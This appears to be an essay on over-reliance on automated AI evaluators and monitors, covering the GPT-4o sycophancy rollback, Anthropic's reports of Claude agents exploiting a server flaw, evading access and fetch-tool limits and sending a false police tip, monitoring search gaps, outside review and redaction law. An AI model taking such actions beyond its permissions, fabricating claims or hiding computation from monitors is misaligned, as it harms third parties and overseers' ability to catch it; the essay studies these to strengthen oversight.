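Every hint in the study was correct, and on the harvest task the hint was also complete. The screen also stated which group used the words more often. Someone who copied the hint into the answer box without reading any of the texts would have counted as a success. The study shows that people can use good information from Spotlight, which is what Hedderich and colleagues set out to test. It cannot show whether people would notice bad or missing information. The shorter times could reflect either efficient reading or giving up early.

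Measuring over-reliance would require a false or incomplete hint, like the lists in the planted-fault experiment proposed earlier. The harvest task could be adapted to use either. A false hint would name words that do not differ between the groups. An incomplete hint would still show only "maize, beans" after the researchers had also replaced the tractors in one group with horses.

Both versions need a comparison with unaided people, since people make mistakes on their own too. Over-reliance is the difference

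O = m₁ − m₀

where m₁ is the share of people who make a particular mistake with the misleading aid and m₀ is the share who make it without any aid. More than half of the unaided participants reported a false difference in the harvest texts, so simply counting errors under a false hint would blame the hint for some mistakes that people would have made anyway.

The version with an incomplete hint would also need more participants, or a difference that is easier to find. If only 25% of people find a difference unaided, over-reliance can lower that figure by at most 25 points. Detecting a fall from 25% to 10% would take about 100 people in each group, four times as many as Hedderich and colleagues had.

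### Experiments in which the aid could mislead

Some of the best evidence on misplaced trust in explanations predates today's chatbots. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, observed 11 data scientists using two popular tools for explaining a model's predictions, and surveyed another 197. The tools draw charts that show how much each input, such as a person's age or education, contributed to a prediction. Many of the data scientists trusted the tools too much or misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

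This matters for comparison tools because the participants were the intended users and had the training that Spotlight's participants lacked. But the study describes only how people behaved with the tools, not how many faults they would have found without them, so it gives no estimate of O.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger set of experiments that does make a controlled comparison. In total, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a simple statistical model. Some could see how the model calculated its prediction, and others saw only the result. The model used either two or eight facts about each flat, but its predictions were the same in every version.

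People who could see the workings of a model with few inputs were better at working out what it would predict, but they did not follow its advice more closely when that would have helped them. People who could see a model's workings were also less able to notice and correct its large mistakes. The researchers think the extra detail overloaded them.

That result counts against the hope that transparency alone will make people more careful. Seeing how a tool reached its answer took up attention that people might otherwise have spent on the flat. The result is hard to apply directly to Spotlight, though, because its output is a list of words from the texts and requires no understanding of the method behind it. The risk seems greater for tools that present internal features or long statistical reports.

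A more recent experiment, reported in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), used an LLM as the aid. In it, 410 people produced more than 7,000 labels on subjective questions about texts. Some saw labels suggested by the LLM, and others worked alone. The suggestions made people more confident but not faster. People also adopted the suggestions often enough to significantly change the overall distribution of labels.

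On subjective questions there may be no right answer, so adopting an LLM's suggestion is not necessarily a mistake. But the resulting labels can inflate an LLM's score when someone uses them to evaluate it. Schroeder and colleagues found that LLMs scored significantly better against labels made with LLM assistance than against labels people had made alone. Suppose an LLM agrees with unaided people on 70% of texts, and people who see its label switch to it in half of the remaining cases. Measured agreement rises to 85%, although the LLM has not improved.

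Any estimate of an LLM judge's recall depends on human labels. If a team lets its labellers see the judge's verdicts, perhaps to save time, they may copy the judge's misses and so inflate the recall estimate. The team would then have even less reason to check the judge.

### Showing evidence and asking for a judgement first

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Rishub Jain, Sophie Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, tested one way to reduce this effect. People checked whether AI-written statements were factually correct, with different kinds of help from an AI assistant. The help made them more accurate overall, but they relied on the assistant too much when it showed its own verdict, its confidence and an explanation. Their trust better matched the assistant's reliability when it showed only search results and relevant evidence.

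Withholding the verdict means people have to read the evidence, and if the assistant is usually right, some of them will reach a worse answer than they would have by copying its verdict. For example, if the assistant is right 90% of the time and people who read the evidence are right 85% of the time, hiding the verdict lowers accuracy by five percentage points. A team might still accept that loss if it wants human checks whose errors differ from the assistant's.

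The same study also combined the two kinds of rating, using the AI's where the AI was confident and a human's where it was not. This combination did better than either alone, and it directs people's limited time to the difficult cases. But when the evaluator is confident and wrong, nobody checks its rating.

Another well-known remedy for over-reliance is to ask people to decide before they see the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, gave 199 participants an AI assistant for a nutrition task in which they chose how to change a meal. In some versions, the AI's recommendation appeared straight away with an explanation. In others, people had to make their own choice first, wait for the recommendation, or click to request it. These three requirements reduced over-reliance significantly more than explanations alone.

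Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, so a company that chooses its tools by user satisfaction will tend to choose less protective ones. The designs also mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, so requiring everyone to write down a judgement first may help least the people who need it most.

Spotlight does fairly well by these standards because it presents words from the texts and gives no verdict on whether a model is safe. An LLM judge that labels a reply "safe" does the opposite, but designers could change its interface to highlight the doubtful passage instead of showing the label.

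However, both remedies apply only to outputs that people are asked to review. If a judge passes 870 of 1,000 replies and the team reads only the 130 it flagged, better evidence about those 130 will not reveal problems in the other 870. The team could mix some of the passed replies into the same queue without labelling them, so that readers can't copy the judge's verdict. That adds reading time, and most of the added replies will be harmless.

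### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update shows what can happen when people do notice something. In its own account, OpenAI describes several kinds of check that it used before releasing a model in April 2025:

- Automated tests measured abilities such as mathematics, coding and chat, and also looked at personality.
- Safety tests could block a launch, but they focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI used tests for problems such as deception and invented facts more to track progress than to stop a release.
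- Experts talked to the model at length, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks".
- A small number of users tried the new version, and OpenAI compared their ratings and usage with those for the old one.

The automated tests and the user trial had looked good, but some of the experts worried about a change in tone and style. None of them explicitly reported sycophancy, even though people at the company had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time.

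The first failure was that none of the evaluations measured sycophancy, so their results could be accurate but reveal little about the fault that mattered. An expert who suspected a problem had no figures to support that suspicion against the favourable results.

The second failure is closer to over-trust. In automation bias, people usually stop checking, but here the experts did check, and OpenAI gave their impressions less weight than the favourable numbers from the user trial. A remedy such as making people judge before they see the metrics would have changed little, because the experts had already formed their own view.

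Those numbers were also not fully independent of the training. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were also among the measures in the user trial. OpenAI thinks this signal helped to weaken the main one that had kept sycophancy in check. Because the model had been trained partly to earn users' approval, its approval from users in the trial was to be expected, whether or not its replies were good for them.

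OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April and monitored it over the weekend. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began the full rollback, which took about a day. OpenAI responded quickly, but the main problem was that the update had already reached ChatGPT's users, who had in effect done the testing.

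OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems on the basis of qualitative signals, even when user trials look good, and to adding tests for sycophancy. The first commitment matters more for faults that nobody has thought to measure, but it will be hard to keep. Experts will sometimes dislike a harmless change in style, and the company will then have to delay an update that scores well on its metrics without knowing whether the experts are right.

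### Claude's actions on real websites

The later incidents at Anthropic involved agents, meaning models that carry out tasks by using software and websites. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which the company published on 9 October 2026, describes four kinds of action that Claude models took on real websites and systems. The models used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around restrictions on data protected by an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid the limits of their page-fetching tool. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal.

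Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip. It claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description of a culprit. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone.

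The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms. Whoever wrote them could reasonably have thought they covered the dangerous cases, much as OpenAI's staff could have thought their tests covered the important behaviour.

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. Bot Mutiny cites news reports that Anthropic told the police nine days later, on 7 October, though Anthropic gives the date as 8 October. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Nearly 90% of that delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip, so faster reporting alone would have shortened it only slightly.

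The consequences were small mainly because the tip was never forwarded to officers. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police were unaware of it until Anthropic told them, and then found it in the website's records, marked as spam. A more convincing message might have taken up investigators' time for weeks before Anthropic found it.

This case is best described as a gap in the rules followed by slow review. It is weak evidence of over-trust in an evaluator, because an unread record of the run was enough for the tip to go unnoticed, even without a false all-clear. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that most of the cases came to light in a review of transcripts that began in July with cybersecurity tests. Anthropic later widened the review to other runs with possible internet access,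 looking first for incidents as severe as those it had already disclosed. It searched for less serious incidents only after finding none that severe.

Looking for the worst incidents first is sensible when there are too many transcripts to read at once. But milder incidents then have to wait, including some that are urgent for the people affected. A block on submitting forms would have avoided the wait, because it stops the message before it goes out, without anyone having to read the transcript.

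As Rijo points out, the report doesn't give the number of incidents or the number of transcripts reviewed, so readers cannot tell from it how often Claude does such things or what share of them the review catches.

### A search that missed part of the record

Over-reliance on an automated check is easier to see in the more serious incidents that preceded these, in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first found three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. It relied on an AI agent to search them because there were so many and it wanted to disclose quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that had also had internet access.

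Anthropic noticed the gap in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. The missing transcripts included a fourth incident, from January. The company had disclosed the first three on 30 July, so the automated search had shaped its public account before anyone found that the search was incomplete. People caught the omission only because they had to go through the material again for another purpose.

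It would be unfair to expect people to have read everything themselves. Anthropic's next search covered about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for signs of internet access such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. At five minutes per transcript, one person would have needed more than 380 working years to read the flagged ones alone.

The second search found all four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. That is reassuring, but four incidents are too few to estimate recall precisely. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and one that caught 70% would do so about 24% of the time. The four were also incidents that Anthropic already knew how to recognise. Since a Claude model was reviewing the behaviour of other Claude models, it may have shared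 some of their mistakes about what counts as acceptable.

The same caution applies to the new monitoring software that Anthropic built after the website incidents. Bot Mutiny reports that the software blocked all of the described cases when Anthropic tested it on them. A tool built in response to known cases should pass that test, and the result does not show how it would handle a new kind of action. Anthropic seems to have recognised this, because it switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

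## Who should have the tools and the findings?

Anthropic's first transcript search missed an incident, and outsiders know this mainly because Anthropic published it. Anyone who lacks the records, or the tools to test a model independently, depends on the developer's own evaluators in this way. Withholding tools and results from people who tune models for harm usually means withholding them from customers, academics and journalists too, because the groups are hard to tell apart.

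How much harm publication can do depends on what people publish. A finding such as "the new version gives dangerous advice in 3% of its replies about money" mostly helps people decide whether to use that version, while a detailed account of a model's refusals is more useful to an attacker.

### Full publication

Under full publication, researchers release their software, their results and enough detail for others to repeat the work. Barez and colleagues favour this for general interpretability methods, because outsiders can then find mistakes.

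*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a framework for deciding when publication is wise. Publication helps attackers if they can use the knowledge and would not have obtained it otherwise. It helps defenders if an adequate defence is possible, someone has the resources to develop it, and it reaches the people at risk. Publishing a flaw in ordinary software often meets the conditions for defence, because the company writes a fix and its customers install it. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that the AI community had borrowed its views on disclosure from computer security, and that it cannot assume publication will favour defenders in the same way. For example, a software update cannot make people less likely to believe a convincing fraudulent email written by a model.

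By these criteria, publishing output comparison tools is fairly easy to justify. Attackers already have a rough substitute, since an ordinary chatbot can compare two batches of replies. A customer who learns of a harmful update can often stay on the old version or switch to another provider. Defence is harder with open-weight models, because nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded.

Later work has not settled how much attackers gain from openness. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) concluded that existing research could not adequately characterise the marginal risk of open-weight models. This weakens the case for restrictions, but it doesn't show that the risk is small.

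Even without a human attacker, sufficiently capable models might learn to hide information from interpretability methods that are in use or published online, for instance by spreading a computation across many components. Barez and colleagues raise this possibility by analogy with models that recognise when someone is testing them. Keeping a method secret would remove only part of the danger, because a developer could cause the same adaptation by using the method on its own models.

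They are also concerned that more precise methods for editing a model's knowledge could make planted falsehoods harder to detect, so they stress access control and auditability in deployed models. These measures limit who can alter a model but not who can read about the method. A company can apply them to a model on its own servers, but not to one that anyone can download.

Full publication makes people less dependent on the developer's evaluators only if outsiders use the tools, and those outsiders may then trust the tools too much. Toolmakers can reduce that problem by publishing the tests their tool failed. Hedderich and colleagues, for example, reported that Premise missed a gender skew of 60% against 50%. Someone with harmful aims could use this information to keep a change too small for the tool to detect, but without it honest users would have no reason to look for small skews themselves.

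### Telling the developer first

Researchers who find a weakness in a deployed model can tell the developer privately and publish after it is fixed. Barez and colleagues recommend this for detailed analyses of how such models fail, and computer security researchers have long worked this way. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in software, normally gives companies 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details.

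The delay protects people only while nobody else finds the same weakness. If others have a chance q of finding it in any given week, the chance that someone does so within w weeks is

1 − (1 − q)^w

If somebody else has a 2% chance of finding the weakness each week, the chance that they find it is 23% within 13 weeks (about 90 days) and 65% within a year. In this invented case, a short delay that ends in a fix is probably worth the risk, but a developer who takes a year leaves users exposed to a weakness that somebody else has probably found.

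Researchers need a deadline after which they publish whether or not the developer has acted. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about suspected model changes, none gave details. The researchers were not reporting dangerous flaws, but the responses suggest that a private enquiry can easily fail to get a useful answer.

The same delay makes little sense for many findings from comparison tools. If an update has made a chatbot give bad medical advice in ordinary conversation, an attacker learns almost nothing useful from a public warning, while patients may be relying on the advice. Publishing at once is better in such cases, though researchers could still withhold any prompts that reliably produce the worst replies.

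Sometimes the developer is the one who made the harmful change. If a researcher finds that a company has deliberately given its model a political slant, telling the company first would give it time to hide the slant better. When an open-weight model has been tampered with, the website that hosts the file is a more sensible first contact than the person who uploaded it.

### Access for vetted evaluators

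A developer can also show its internal evidence to a few outside evaluators under agreed terms. METR has done several such assessments. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The pilot assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents inside the companies, where the public normally sees nothing.

METR carried out a longer assessment at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, who held about fifteen interviews. This staffing amounts to roughly half a year's work for one person. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

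Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR's evaluators received benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal training metrics. This was more access than METR had expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it mostly checked how Anthropic interpreted its own measurements. Such a check can expose a bad inference, but it is less likely to reveal behaviour that Anthropic never measured.

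Anthropic widened METR's access while that assessment was still under way. According to a Japanese news article, 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff were getting nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment team. The company also provided hardware and desks, and it cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis.

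Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had committed the company to such access in September. He called on other leading developers to do the same and compared the arrangement to the way regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, whereas Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes. Gyges also thinks METR is too small for the job and too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that, under the independence rules for accountants, METR as an organisation would probably have to step aside because of conflicts of interest.

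Gyges is right that oversight is weak when access depends on the developer's goodwill. But those ties have not stopped METR from publishing unwelcome conclusions. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which also drew on non-public material, found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Still, the public can judge METR's independence only by what it published, and cannot know whether METR softened or dropped other criticisms to keep its access.

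Vetted access protects well against misuse because only a few people, who have agreed to protect the details, learn a model's specific weaknesses. It also gives everyone else a second opinion. But people who cannot see the evidence may then rely too much on the evaluator instead of the developer, and the evaluator also misses some problems. METR's assessments concentrate on severe risks from advanced AI, so a customer who wants to know whether the latest version treats women differently or flatters its users will learn little from them and still needs a public tool.

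### Public reports with passages removed

Developers often redact risk reports before publishing them, and may show the full version to an outside reviewer. In October 2025, METR (2025) read an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models and a draft of the company's internal review. When METR (2026) reviewed the corresponding report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, it saw five passages that were not in the public version.

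The clearest evidence of what such removals can hide concerns Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026). In one section, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. The public version has an appendix on how the company monitors internal use of its models, including evaluations of the monitoring and a list of its important limitations, so readers had a lot of information for judging the argument.

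*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the internal version for METR. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had removed from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

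A careful reader of the public report would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much, and could not have corrected the mistake from the report alone. Jurkovic and colleagues could at least tell the public which way the missing evidence pointed without revealing the examples. The terms of their review allowed Anthropic to veto it or redact any part, but the company redacted nothing. The reviewers made only minor changes after its feedback and did not alter any conclusion.

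Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They relied entirely on the internal report and did not test the monitoring themselves. Anthropic may have had good reasons to remove the examples. The removals also concerned the strength of one safeguard and did not overturn the main conclusion about risk. A single report cannot show how often redaction misleads people, or whether it usually makes safeguards look better than they are.

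There is nevertheless reason to expect that pattern even from an honest company, because a detailed example of something a monitor missed can help a person or a model evade it, while an example of something it caught is much less useful. A company that removes only dangerous details will therefore tend to remove the failures. Suppose an internal report describes 30 rule violations, of which the monitor caught 22, or 73%. The company removes ten of them from the public version, including six that the monitor missed. Readers now see 18 catches out of 20, or 90%. The company could avoid misleading them by publishing the catch rate for all 30, which would hardly help an attacker.

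Removing a caveat can have a similar effect. In the same report's section on automated research, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its work significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, but that Anthropic also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

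Redaction went much further in METR's own account of its work at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it had taken out confidential details that might help rival companies move faster. That concern is about competition and the pace of AI progress, not harmful tuning, so the episode is little evidence on whether results from comparison tools are too dangerous to publish. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

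The terms of that assessment allowed METR to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended significantly on what was missing. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers who know that most of the best evidence is missing can treat the conclusion with suitable caution, but they cannot do this if passages are removed without notice. Even so, METR found it hard to describe some redactions clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to keep secret.

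Redactions do not always matter this much. In the pilot with four companies, METR found that none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions, except in cases it noted explicitly. Readers need such a statement from someone who has seen both the redacted and unredacted versions, because the amount of missing text is a poor guide to its importance.

### What the law lets developers remove

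Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025 and that most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to require some practices by law. These laws and codes have to resolve the same conflict between secrecy and outside scrutiny. California and the European Union require or expect large developers to publish safety documents but let them remove sensitive material. New York's legislature took a similar approach in the first version of its RAISE Act, which it passed in June 2025 and later amended to bring it closer to California's law.

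| | What developers publish | What they may remove | What officials receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model that summarises the assessment of catastrophic risks | Material whose removal is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey the law | Regular summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use |
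| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 version | A safety and security protocol | Material whose removal is necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or privacy, or that the law makes confidential | On request, a copy of the protocol with only the redactions that federal law requires |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Summaries of the safety framework and model reports, where these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risks | Details that would undermine safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information | The framework and model reports, redacted only where national security law requires it |

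The European code binds only the companies that sign it, but they can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its approach is most helpful where a detail is dangerous, because officials can check the complete evidence even if the public cannot. This works only if the EU's AI Office has enough skilled staff to read what it receives. The first version of New York's act gave officials similar access, but they had to ask for it.

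SB 53 relies more on what the developer tells the public. A developer that redacts a document must say what kind of redaction it made and why, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow, and must keep the unredacted information for five years. This prohibits undisclosed redactions and preserves the evidence for a later investigation. But a note such as "we removed examples of monitoring results to protect cybersecurity" could satisfy the requirement without warning readers that the removed results were worse than the published ones. METR's right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material is more useful to readers.

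The same law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. In principle, a redaction could make a report misleading even if every remaining sentence were true. But the law exempts statements made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so a company with a plausible security reason for each redaction would probably be hard to prosecute.

These rules also cover far fewer changes than a comparison tool can reveal. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by outcomes such as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. The European code covers systemic risks such as help with biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. A sycophantic update, a shift in how a model portrays doctors or a model that gives risky financial advice would usually fall outside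 both. To learn about these everyday faults, outsiders still depend on voluntary release notes and what they can find with public tools.

### How EU law treats automation bias

The EU's AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias. Article 14, on human oversight, requires providers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of their own tendency to rely too much on the output. Those people must also be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or override its output, and stop it.

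Many systems used for hiring, credit scoring, marking exams and certain medical purposes count as high-risk. An LLM judge or comparison tool doesn't become high-risk just because a developer uses it to evaluate a chatbot. The article also concerns people who oversee a high-risk system in use, not staff who decide whether a new model is ready for release. It would not have covered the OpenAI employees who weighed good test results against their colleagues' unease about GPT-4o.

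Older research on automation found that training and instructions fail to prevent automation bias. If that holds here, making people aware of the bias is a weak remedy, even where Article 14 applies. The article has a stronger rule for one use, identifying people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with some exceptions for policing, migration and border control.

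That rule guards against acting on a false match, so it would not help find a person the system failed to recognise. To look for harm that its evaluator missed, a developer would have to apply the idea to the outputs the evaluator passed, for instance by having two people separately read a random sample before each release. The AI Act does not require this for an ordinary chatbot, but a developer could do it without publishing anything that would help someone tune a model to cause harm.
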